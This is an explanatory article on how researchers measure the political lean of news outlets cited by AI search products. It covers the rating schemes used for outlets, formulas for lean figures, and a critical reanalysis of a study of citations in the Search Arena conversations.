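# Political lean of the news outlets cited by AI search products

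## AI search products and the outlets they cite

An AI search product retrieves web pages, writes an answer from them and links to some of them. These links are called citations. Perplexity and OpenAI's ChatGPT search answer conversationally, while Google's AI Overview is an AI-written summary that appears above the ordinary search results. When someone asks about news or politics, some of the citations lead to newspapers, broadcasters and news sites, many of which have a reputation for leaning left or right.

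Researchers have begun to measure whether the mix of outlets cited by AI search products leans politically. They collect a large number of answers, extract the links, look up each outlet in a rating scheme that scores outlets for political lean or reliability, and add up the scores. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of news citations that go to left-leaning outlets. This number is rather hard to interpret because it depends on the product, what users asked, which outlets the product could access, and who rated them.

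### From a question to a cited answer

AI search systems typically combine a large language model, which writes text, with a web search engine, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). Google's guide for website owners describes how the two work together in Google's products.

The language model first turns the question into several search queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The retriever then finds matching pages in Google's index of the web, using the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. The system reviews those pages and uses them to write a response, which it shows with links to supporting pages. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation.

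A page can appear in Google's AI search features only if Google has indexed it and can show a snippet of it in ordinary results. The site's settings in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, must also include it in those features.

A political question goes through the same steps. If two people ask whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, the model might search for "minimum wage job losses" for one and "minimum wage child poverty" for the other, though neither person typed either phrase. The two searches will return different pages, probably from different kinds of outlet.

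Someone outside the company who counts links can't tell why an answer cites no conservative outlet. The retriever may have found none, it may have found several that the model didn't cite, or the outlets may have blocked the product's crawler. ChatGPT search and Perplexity have the same two main parts, but each company chooses what to search and which links to show, so Google's description is only a rough guide to them.

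### Outlet lean, article slant and answer slant

Public debate about "biased AI" conflates three things that need separate measurements. Outlet lean is the left-right position of a whole news outlet. Article slant is the slant of the cited page. Answer slant is the slant of the text that the model writes. Research on citations mostly measures outlet lean because one score per outlet covers every link to that outlet, whereas measuring article slant would require a person or program to read each page.

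An outlet's political lean can differ from that of the cited page, and both can differ from that of the AI's answer. If an answer about gun control links to a newspaper that raters place left of centre, the linked page could be an editorial in favour of stricter laws, a news agency report that right-leaning papers also ran, or a guest column by a Republican senator. The citation gets the same left-of-centre score in each case. A model may also cite a conservative outlet to rebut it, or write an even-handed summary using facts from left-leaning papers.

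In June 2026, the Washington Post tested the political slant of chatbot answers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It put political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, asked for answers of at most 30 words, and judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%.

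Schaul rated the arguments and did not count links, so those scores contain no information about outlets. A model can produce a 30-word argument from its training without retrieving a page. Schaul's article can be misread on this point because it reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, "cited left-leaning arguments more often", where "cited" means "put forward". Mediaite reported the result under the headline *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, which a reader could easily take to cover everything a chatbot does, including the links it provides.

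The companies disputed the test. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, objected that most people do not use its products this way and that Claude generally has more room for context. These objections concern the slant of the answers, so resolving them would not settle the question of cited outlets. OpenAI's test of its own models does not settle it either. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes this test, which uses prompts ranging from neutral to politically charged wording to look for bias in what the model writes.

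The political lean of the cited outlets may well be related to the slant of the answers, because the model writes from the pages it retrieves. A study would have to measure both on the same answers to show that they are related.

### How researchers collect the answers

An audit is a study that measures a system's output from outside, either by sending it queries or by collecting its answers. Researchers audited ordinary search engines and news aggregators for years before AI search appeared. The method suits AI search because the companies keep their ranking systems and most of their usage records private.

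In one type of study, researchers choose the queries and submit them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2.8 million AI and ordinary search results from 243 countries. The advantage of keeping the queries the same is that any difference between the two years must come from Google's policies or technology, not from new habits among users.

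The weakness of scripted queries is that the findings depend on which queries are chosen. Questions about abortion and climate policy may well bring up different outlets from questions about border crossings and crime. Aral and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling at random from nine collections of real searches, but those collections include searches about shopping and Covid, which are some way from the political news people usually have in mind when they ask about lean. Scripted queries also leave out the user's earlier conversation with the chatbot.

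The alternative is to collect real users' conversations with the products, as *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* does. This captures questions in people's own words, but the people who share their conversations with researchers are seldom a cross-section of the public, and the researchers can't control the wording. The paper cites earlier work on search engines which found that users' queries differ in political orientation and that the results differ with them. If one product's users happen to word their questions in a more left-leaning way, the product will seem to lean left. Putting each question to more than one product avoids some of this problem. Aral and colleagues make a similar criticism of most studies of how often people encounter AI search results, which they say do not separate changes in the results from changes in what people type.

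Both kinds of audit require many answers because only a small share of citations go to news sites. Both also go out of date quickly. In the United States, Aral and colleagues got an AI answer to 42% of their queries in 2024 and 67% a year later.

### How many people get news this way

In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from AI chatbots often or sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. By comparison, 70% of adults got news from search engines at least sometimes. In mid-October, a few weeks before the midterms, 8% of US adults said they used chatbots for election information, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

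The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, and that 1% of people called AI their main news source. Weekly use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. It was also above average among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%).

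In the Reuters Institute's data, use of AI for news is not rising in the US or the UK, as Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* points out, whereas Pew found a clear rise in the US. Both may be right, because the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use and published in June, while Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots and did its survey at the end of August. Looser questions find higher use. Schaul mentions a March survey by the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College in which nearly half of Americans occasionally used AI for news.

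Questions about chatbots also miss people who see AI answers in an ordinary search engine. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) cites an earlier Pew survey which found that about 60% of US adults read Google's AI Overviews. It is unclear how much news they get there. For some news queries, especially on breaking stories, Google shows a row of articles instead of an Overview, though the Reuters Institute found Overviews on searches for the background to the news. The share of Americans who sometimes read news in AI answers is therefore probably above Pew's 15%, but none of these surveys measures it directly.

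Few people who see an AI summary go on to the outlets themselves. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a study for Pew, Lieb (2025) found that in March 2025 people followed an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary, against 15% when they did not. The summary may not be the cause, since the searches that trigger one may need fewer clicks anyway.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These are percentages of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the 4% represents roughly four in nine of those users. Respondents may also overstate how often they click.

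The choice of outlets matters even though so few people click through to them. On an ordinary results page, readers choose from a list, but an AI search product chooses for them and passes on the outlet's facts, and perhaps its framing, without showing them the page. A reader who never opens the link will not notice if the source is an opinion column. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% also ask them to assess whether a news source is reliable.

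The links also affect readers who don't click them. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. A familiar newspaper's name under an answer may have the same effect. But for a reader who neither clicks nor looks at the names, the outlets matter only as far as they shape the text, so answer slant would be a better measure.

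### What a claim of lean has to specify

The claim that "AI search leans left" can be true or false depending on what exactly it means. Researchers can determine whether there is any lean by counting citations, once they have decided which links are news and how to treat outlets with no rating.

The count needs a baseline to compare the cited outlets with. One option is an even split between left and right, though few real sources of news would meet it. Another is ordinary search results. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* reviews earlier audits suggesting that Google's results tend to show more left-leaning sources. An AI product could therefore cite mostly left-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than the search engine its users would otherwise have opened.

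An average over all products and questions can also hide differences. Two products may lean by different amounts, and one product may cite different outlets on immigration than on health care, or when the same question is worded conservatively rather than liberally.

Finally, the finding may depend on the rating scheme. Some schemes have people judge an outlet's content, while others use the politics of its audience, and they cover different sets of outlets. If the same links place a product on the left under one scheme and in the centre under another, the difference comes from the ratings.

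## How outlets are rated for political lean and reliability

AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) have people judge what an outlet publishes. The DomainDemo dataset instead records which party's voters share links to the outlet. All four place outlets on a left-to-right scale, but the midpoint means something different in each.

### Editorial ratings of lean

AllSides, a US company, rates each outlet from -6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). Outlets between -0.99 and +0.99 are Center, those up to 2.99 on either side are Lean Left or Lean Right, and the rest are Left or Right.

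AllSides' most detailed method is the Editorial Review. It uses six to nine reviewers, with equal numbers from the left, center and right. Each reviewer first assesses the outlet alone, then the panel discusses it and each reviewer gives it a numerical bias rating. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group, then averages the three results. The panel can replace the final result if all its members agree on a different rating. Reviewers have no scoring rubric because AllSides thinks fixed weights introduce bias. In its example, averaging a neutral photo with a sensational headline would make a story look only moderately biased.

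AllSides also runs Blind Bias Surveys, in which members of the public rate articles without knowing which outlet published them. A survey in August and September 2025 had 543 respondents. The two methods can give different results. AllSides rated The Epoch Times Right until a survey in 2020, in which just under 65% of respondents considered its content Center. A panel then reviewed the outlet and settled on Lean Right. In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a form of Editorial Review in which reviewers work independently, so they have less chance to persuade each other.

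A Center rating means that Americans, on average, would place the outlet in the middle. AllSides' *Media Bias* page warns that a Center outlet is not necessarily better, because it may still leave out important perspectives.

Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and episodes, then calculates the outlet's score from those ratings. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues describe the process as of July 2026 in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*. Three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, score an article from -42 to +42 for bias and from 0 to 64 for reliability. If their scores are within eight points of each other, Ad Fontes averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may change their scores, and a second panel takes over if they still can't agree. A website needs at least 15 rated articles for a full rating. Staff choose prominent articles because many publishers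 promote their most opinionated work.

Ad Fontes gives articles further from zero more weight in an outlet's score, using a formula it keeps private. As a result, the New York Times scores as left-leaning and the Wall Street Journal as right-leaning largely because of their opinion pages, and their news reports may be closer to the centre than those scores suggest. AllSides often rates opinion pages separately, but a researcher who looks up only the domain must then choose between two ratings.

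Ad Fontes ties its scale to the positions of current US politicians, so the scale shifts when the parties do. An outlet can be rated in the middle because it argues for centrist positions, balances left-wing and right-wing arguments, reports facts with little comment, or isn't political.

MBFC uses a rubric. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, reviewers score an outlet from -10 to +10 in four categories, which have these weights:

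- economic policy, from communism to radical laissez-faire capitalism: 35%;
- social values, including abortion, immigration and climate change: 35%;
- balance in straight news reporting: 15%;
- bias in editorials and opinion pieces: 15%.

In MBFC's worked example, an outlet scores -2.5 on economics, -7.5 on social values, -5 on news balance and 0 on editorials. The weighted total is about -4.3, which falls in the Left-Center band (-2.0 to -4.9). Outlets between -1.9 and +1.9 are "Least Biased".

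The positions an outlet promotes therefore make up 70% of its score, and the balance of its news reporting only 15%. An outlet with -5 in both policy categories would score -3.5, or Left-Center, even if its news and editorials both received a neutral zero. The middle of the scale stands for a mixed economy and balanced social views, as Americans understand those terms.

MBFC's reviewers read at least 10 headlines and five full stories, and its primary editor has the final say. The current rubric dates from January 2025, so outlets that MBFC has not reviewed since then presumably still have ratings from its previous method.

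Critics object that editorial ratings rest on personal judgement and small samples. Journalism publications made this complaint about Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) in 2018, and one called its method unscientific. MBFC replies that no accepted scientific standard for measuring bias exists, and that fixed categories and published evidence reduce the subjectivity. AllSides accepts the criticism and calls bias "ultimately subjective". On that view, a study that uses AllSides ratings measures how Americans perceive the cited outlets.

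Two research librarians argued in 2021 that the Ad Fontes chart creates a false equivalence between left and right and treats the political centre as free of bias. Another critic complained that the chart placed Russell Brand closer to "unbiased" than the Washington Post. Ad Fontes replied in Poynter (2023) that this misreads the chart, because the horizontal axis shows only how far a source leans left or right, and reliability has its own axis. The reply is fair, but a study that uses only the lean scores loses the distinction between lean and reliability.

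### Scores based on the audience

Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, look at who shares each domain instead of judging its content. They matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records by full name, then compared locations for names with fewer than 10 exact matches. They accepted a match only if the name was unique within the same city or state in both datasets. They collected the links these people shared between May 2011 and April 2022, and kept every domain that at least 50 of them had shared.

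Many US states do not record party registration, so the team mainly used estimates of each person's party from TargetSmart, a company that sells voter data. For people registered as Democrats or Republicans, the estimates match the registration 94% of the time. The lean score leaves out independents and compares the two parties:

*P* = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

Here *r* is the share of the panel's Republicans who shared the domain at least once, and *d* is the share of its Democrats who did. A score of -1 means only Democrats shared the domain, and +1 means only Republicans did. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared a site, it would score (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or +0.33. CNN scores -0.132, so Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

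A site scores zero when equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared it. Yang and colleagues warn that a score of zero is not necessarily politically neutral. Democrats on the panel shared an average of 74.9 different domains and Republicans 54.5, so a site that made up the same fraction of each party's sharing would score about -0.16, slightly to the left of CNN.

An outlet's audience can lean differently from its content, so AllSides does not consider readers' politics in its ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not evaluate content, but cite earlier research which found that audiences and content tend to lean the same way.

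The politics of an outlet's readers and the slant of its coverage seem most likely to differ in local news. Wickedlocal.com, a news site in the Boston area, scores -0.387, while news9.com in Oklahoma City scores +0.297. Both scores may largely reflect where their readers live. Kelly McBride, a journalism ethics specialist, raised a related problem with editorial ratings in Poynter (2021). She said it makes little sense to rate local outlets for bias because they respond to communities with different politics.

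DomainDemo counts people who quoted a link to mock it the same as people who recommended it. Its panel is younger and whiter than registered voters as a whole. Its sharing data end in April 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so the scores miss newer outlets and any later change in an outlet's audience. But it covers over 129,000 domains, compared with about 2,400 sources at AllSides.

### Ratings of reliability

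Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites out of 100 using nine weighted criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers commonly treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does. None of the criteria concerns political lean.

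Conservatives argue that political lean affects the scores anyway. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, found in a 2021 study that NewsGuard rated left-leaning outlets higher than right-leaning ones. In 2024 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into the company. Its co-founder Gordon Crovitz replied that many conservative outlets scored higher than similar left-leaning ones, with the Daily Caller ahead of the Daily Beast and the Wall Street Journal ahead of the New York Times. NewsGuard had lowered the Times from 100 to 87.5 that year for not separating opinion from news clearly enough.

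Neither argument is conclusive. A gap between the average scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets could come from biased raters or from real differences in how the outlets work. A few well-chosen pairs can't rule out a gap in the averages. Settling the matter would require checking the individual judgements, for example by having reviewers with different politics apply the nine criteria to the same pages without knowing which outlet published them.

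In late 2024 Brendan Carr, who went on to chair the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of censorship and wrote to technology companies to discourage them from working with it. Some legal experts said this pressure raised First Amendment concerns. The second Trump administration closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which ended the department's support for NewsGuard. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded that several media rating firms, including Ad Fontes, provide details of their finances, methods and industry relationships. Vanessa Otero, who runs Ad Fontes, called the demands excessive, but the company said it would cooperate.

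Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates factual reporting separately from lean, on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency about matters such as ownership and funding 25%, and one-sidedness 10%. Outlets that score below 2 are rated High or Very High for factual reporting, and those that score 6.5 or more are rated Low or Very Low.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) counts failed fact checks from the past five years and ignores errors that the outlet corrected. Ten failures give an outlet the worst score in that category, whether it published 1,000 articles or 100,000. Large outlets that fact-checkers watch closely may therefore score worse than obscure ones with the same error rate. MBFC also publishes an overall credibility rating that gives "Least Biased" outlets three points and Left or Right outlets one, so studies that use this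 rating partly measure political lean.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of perennial sources, where they record the outcomes of repeated disputes over whether articles may cite a source. The main categories are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources altogether. The list has no numerical scores, and some outlets have different entries for different subjects.

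The list has no left-right scale either, and Wikipedia's rules allow biased sources if they are reliable. Conservative critics complain that editors treat CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics. The list is also of limited use for studying AI citations because it contains only sources that Wikipedia editors have argued about, so most local papers are missing.

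*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) combines several reliability ratings into one score for 11,520 domains. The ratings come from NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes, a panel of eight fact-checkers, a collection of lists of problem sites, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is often called PC1, short for first principal component.

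Principal component analysis is easiest to picture with two raters. Each outlet is a point on a graph, with one rater's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the raters mostly agree, the points form a long, narrow cloud along a diagonal. The analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out, and an outlet's position on that line becomes its combined score. Lin and colleagues did the same in 16 dimensions, one for each set of ratings (some sources rate more than one quality). The combined score is a weighted sum in which ratings that move together count for more.

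Reuters scores 1.00 on the first principal component of the ratings (PC1), the New York Times 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53, the Daily Caller 0.47, Daily Kos 0.41 and Breitbart 0.30. PC1 accounts for 68% of the variation across all the ratings, which suggests that the raters are largely measuring the same thing.

The 68% probably overstates the raters' agreement. Most domains lacked most ratings; Lin and colleagues had Ad Fontes ratings for only 283 domains, about 2.5% of the total. They used a machine-learning model to fill the gaps, generated several completed datasets, and kept the one in which the raters agreed most. The published PC1 scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish them, but including them gives very similar results.

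PC1 partly depends on political lean, because the 16 sets include MBFC and Ad Fontes ratings of how unbiased an outlet is. A strongly partisan outlet will therefore tend to score lower, even if its facts are right. If a study reports that an AI search product avoids both low-quality outlets and strongly partisan ones, these may be partly the same finding.

### How well the schemes agree

Yang and colleagues compared DomainDemo with other lean scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two schemes put outlets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

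| Compared with DomainDemo | Outlets in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audience scores from Facebook (2015) | 398 | 0.94 |
| Audience scores from Facebook (2023) | 2,480 | 0.92 |
| MBFC | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| AllSides | 189 | 0.74 |
| AllSides community votes | 189 | 0.61 |
| Paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

Audience-based scores agree closely with one another, even across two social networks. They agree less well with editorial ratings, probably because they measure an outlet's audience rather than its content.

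Lin and colleagues compared reliability ratings from their six sources and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.86 between pairs. The sources are not fully independent, since the Iffy index takes its list from MBFC's low-credibility ratings. High correlations also don't rule out a bias shared by all the raters, which Lin and colleagues note would carry over into the combined score.

Correlations also don't show where a scheme puts its dividing lines. If one scheme placed every outlet two points further left than another, the two would correlate perfectly but give very different numbers of left-leaning outlets. Reliability scores have the same problem. When Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and drew the line at 0.60, 80% of the outlets the fact-checkers rated fell below it, compared with only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Some of the gap is because the two groups rated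 different outlets.

### From citations to a lean figure

To calculate the lean of an AI search product's citations, a researcher reduces each link to its domain, so that a link to a New York Times article becomes nytimes.com. The researcher keeps the domains that appear on a list of news outlets, looks up each one in a rating scheme, and combines the scores, usually in one of two ways.

The simpler way is to sort the outlets into left, center and right and count the citations in each group:

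Left share = citations of left-leaning outlets / citations of all rated outlets

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* uses DomainDemo scores to rate outlets' political lean. It counts outlets below -0.33 as left-leaning, those above +0.33 as right-leaning, and those in between, such as CNN, as center. An outlet is left-leaning by this measure if Democrats were at least about twice as likely as Republicans to share it.

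The alternative is a citation-weighted mean, in which each outlet's score *s* counts as many times as the product cited the outlet, *n*:

Mean lean = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Both formulas leave out outlets with no score, so a study should also report its coverage:

Coverage = citations of rated outlets / citations of all news outlets

Suppose a product cites five news outlets 100 times in total. The outlets and numbers here are invented.

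| Outlet | Citations | Lean score | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| National newspaper | 40 | -0.40 | Left |
| News agency | 30 | -0.10 | Center |
| Business paper | 10 | +0.10 | Center |
| Conservative broadcaster | 10 | +0.60 | Right |
| New regional site | 10 | none | Unknown |

Coverage is 90%. Of the 90 citations with a score, 44% go to left-leaning outlets, 44% to center outlets and 11% to right-leaning outlets. The weighted mean is (−16 − 3 + 1 + 6) / 90, or about −0.13. A researcher could correctly report either that the product cites left-leaning outlets four times as often as right-leaning ones or that its average citation is close to the center.

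The mean and the shares respond to different changes. If the national newspaper scored -0.32 instead of -0.40, it would move into the center group and the left share would drop from 44% to zero, while the mean would shift only from -0.13 to -0.10. If the conservative broadcaster scored +0.90, the mean would again move to -0.10, but the shares would stay the same. Reporting both measures therefore helps, as does checking whether any heavily cited outlet scores close to a dividing line.

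Weighting by citations also affects the average, since it makes the mean describe the links that users see. If each rated outlet in the example counted once, the average would be +0.05, slightly to the right, and would describe the set of outlets that the product cites.

Coverage matters because an unrated outlet can change the results. If the regional site leaned left, the left share of all 100 citations would be 50%, and if it leaned right, the right share would be 20%. Depending on its lean, the mean could be anywhere from -0.22 to -0.02 on a scale from -1 to +1. With 60% coverage, the possible range would be far wider. The unrated outlets are also unlikely to be a random sample, because raters tend to start with large, well-known outlets.

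A rating set's coverage can be measured as the share of outlets it scores or the share of citations that go to those outlets. The share of citations is usually higher because the well-known outlets that products cite most are more likely to have scores. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, DomainDemo had lean scores for 91.7% of the 1,795 news domains, and these scored domains received 98.6% of the news citations. PC1 had quality scores for only 71.5% of the domains, covering 80.8% of the citations. Missing scores could therefore hardly change the study's lean figures, but nearly one in five news citations has no quality score.

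## Lean by product in real user conversations

Kai-Cheng Yang, who led the work on DomainDemo, used its scores to compare the news outlets that AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity cited in 24,069 real conversations. The resulting paper, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, concludes that all three providers' citations show a "pronounced liberal bias". Its figures better support the narrower claim that the models rarely cited outlets that Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to share.

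### The Search Arena conversations

The conversations come from Search Arena, a public website for comparing AI search models (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, *Search Arena*, 2025). A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer. The data cover 18 March to 8 May 2025, and about half of the conversations include a vote.

Each question goes to two models, so the three providers answer a broadly similar mix of questions. The mixes differ somewhat because the site showed some models more often than others and added some later.

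The United States had the largest share of visitors, but only 18.7%, followed by Russia with 9.9% and Germany with 5.9%. The most common subjects of the English questions were technology comparisons (22%), market analysis (12%) and entertainment characters (11%), so most of the news citations probably come from answers to questions that have little to do with politics.

The models also differ from the products that most people use. Search Arena accessed them through companies' interfaces for software developers, and Miroyan and colleagues point out that the version OpenAI offers developers differs from ChatGPT's search feature. Google's entries were Gemini models with access to Google Search, not AI Overviews.

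### Left, center and right shares

Yang extracted 366,087 citations from the answers of 12 models and found that 9% were to news sites. Models from the same provider cited much the same outlets. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no outlets in common, pairs of models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The paper therefore reports most results by provider.

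| Provider | News share of all citations | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 19.1% | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
| Google | 7.9% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |

The last three columns are percentages of the news citations that have a DomainDemo score. The figures come from the chart in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* because the paper's text swaps the center shares of Google and Perplexity. With the text's numbers, Google's three shares would add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%.

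Google's left-leaning share is nearly twice OpenAI's. But OpenAI has the smallest right-leaning share, so it cited about 48 left-leaning links for every right-leaning one, compared with 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity. OpenAI therefore leans left the least when measured by left-leaning share, but the most when measured by the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning links. The ratio is much less precise, because OpenAI's right-leaning share of 0.3% is only about 20 links. Across all three providers, roughly 300 of the 32,865 links went to right-leaning outlets.

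A high share of OpenAI's citations go to news, but its answers contain fewer news links on average than Perplexity's. OpenAI's models attached fewer than two links of any kind to the average answer, whereas Perplexity's attached more than nine. That is about one news link for every three OpenAI answers and seven for every ten Perplexity answers. Perplexity accounts for 60% of the news citations in the data, so any average across the three providers mostly describes Perplexity.

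### How a few outlets shape a provider's score

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Together with the Financial Times, Axios and Time, they received just over half, and DomainDemo places all five outlets in the center. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 31.9% at Google and 28.5% at Perplexity. Perplexity cited 1,430 different news sites, Google 881 and OpenAI 707.

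Reuters and the Associated Press are news agencies, which sell their reports to outlets across the political spectrum. Each link to an agency's own site counts as a center citation and lowers the left and right percentages. If a model links to the same report on a newspaper's site, the citation gets the newspaper's score instead. A provider's lean can therefore change even if it relies on the same articles.

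OpenAI's models send readers to a more central set of outlets mainly because they cite the two agencies so often. Their other news citations look much like those of the other providers. Without the agencies, about 22% of OpenAI's remaining news citations would go to left-leaning outlets, compared with about 24% for Perplexity and 27% for Google.

Left-leaning outlets fill 12 of the 60 places in the three providers' top-20 lists, and eight of those 12 go to foreign sites. El País, Le Monde, Al Jazeera and The Hindu appear once each, while the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC appear twice each. Their scores come from American voters, so they are weak evidence of where an outlet like El País stands in Spanish politics. The New York Times, CNN, NPR and the Guardian are all in the center group rather than the left-leaning one.

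It is unclear how much of each provider's left-leaning share foreign outlets explain, because more than half of its left-leaning citations went to outlets outside its top 20. The "news" category is also broad. Google's top 20 includes Healthline, TechRadar, PCMag and two sites about comics and films, and an article comparing laptops counts as much as one about Congress.

### What remains after accounting for the question

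Yang used linear regression to check whether the differences between providers persist when the questions and answers are otherwise similar. The analysis covers 9,098 pairs of an English question and an answer that cites at least one news site. It predicts the percentage of an answer's news links that go to left-leaning outlets, and makes a separate prediction for right-leaning outlets. The variables held constant are:

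- the user's country;
- the length of the question and the answer;
- the number of links and the percentage that go to news;
- the length of the conversation and the answer's place in it;
- the type of request, such as a factual lookup or a recommendation;
- the topic and a numerical summary of the question's meaning.

Each result below is a difference in percentage points from the starting case, in which a US user asks a Perplexity model for a recommendation.

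| | Left-leaning share | Right-leaning share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value (intercept) | 18.5% | 2.5% |
| Google instead of Perplexity | +4.0 | -0.9 |
| OpenAI instead of Perplexity | -2.8 | -0.4 (not significant) |
| Request for guidance instead of a recommendation | -6.5 | -1.1 (not significant) |
| User in Russia instead of the US | +10.2 | -0.9 (not significant) |
| User in Mexico instead of the US | +10.3 | +5.5 |

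The paper presents the two intercepts as confirmation of a persistent left-leaning tendency. An intercept is the model's prediction when every other variable, including the number of links, is zero. No answer in the data has zero links, since each one cites at least one news site. A more realistic case is the first answer in a conversation, with nine links, three of them to news, and average values for everything else. For that answer, the regression predicts that about 16% of the news links will go to left-leaning outlets and a little over 1% to right-leaning ones. The gap is still wide, but the regression can't show whether it is wider than it should be, because none of the variables measures how many suitable right-leaning pages were available.

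The provider differences are more informative. Google is 11.8 points to the left of OpenAI in the raw shares and 6.7 points to the left in the regression. The gap between these figures may come from differences in the questions and answers, from leaving out other languages, or from counting each answer equally instead of each link. The paper doesn't separate these explanations, but the order of the providers is the same in both analyses.

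None of the ten topics has a statistically significant effect on the left-leaning share, so Yang infers that the citation patterns come mainly from the AI systems and not from what users ask. The evidence for this is weak. None of the topics is politics; the closest is "news updates", and the others include song lyrics, diet and stock prices. The regression also includes 20 numbers that summarise each question's meaning, and 11 are significantly related to the left-leaning share. Because these numbers overlap with the topics, including them may have hidden the topics' effect. Those 11 relationships and the result for guidance requests show that the questions matter in some way.

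The full regression explains only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share, partly because most answers have few news links. The share for an answer with one news link can only be 0% or 100%.

### Testing the phrase "pronounced liberal bias"

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* supports its claim of a left-leaning bias with the finding that left-leaning and center outlets together received over 98% of news citations. Most of those citations went to center outlets. Center and right-leaning outlets together received between 74% and 86%, depending on the provider, and that doesn't show a conservative bias. The paper also describes the outlets that each provider cites unusually often as overwhelmingly left-leaning, but of the 60 such outlets it lists, 14 are left-leaning, 45 are center and one has no score.

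Citations in the center group could still lean to one side, because the group includes outlets that Democrats are nearly twice as likely as Republicans to share. The paper gives no average score to check this. A narrower center group would produce a larger left-leaning share.

The shortage of right-leaning outlets is harder to dismiss because it is very large and appears for all three providers. Whether it is bias depends on what right-leaning share one should expect, and the paper gives no figure for that. An even split would be fair only if both sides published similar amounts of relevant and reliable material.

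Web text used to train language models gives a rough idea of how much left- and right-leaning news is available to cite. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counts documents from 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets in several large collections. In RefinedWeb, one of these collections, 1.34% of documents came from the left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from the right-leaning ones, a ratio of about six to one. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of Google's citations, so at the same ratio right-leaning outlets would have received about 4%. They received 0.8%.

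By this standard, the models cited right-leaning outlets even less than the supply would suggest. But the comparison is loose. That study has no center group and counts an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles lean left than right, so outlets that Yang places in the center may count as left-leaning there. Training text also differs from a search engine's index.

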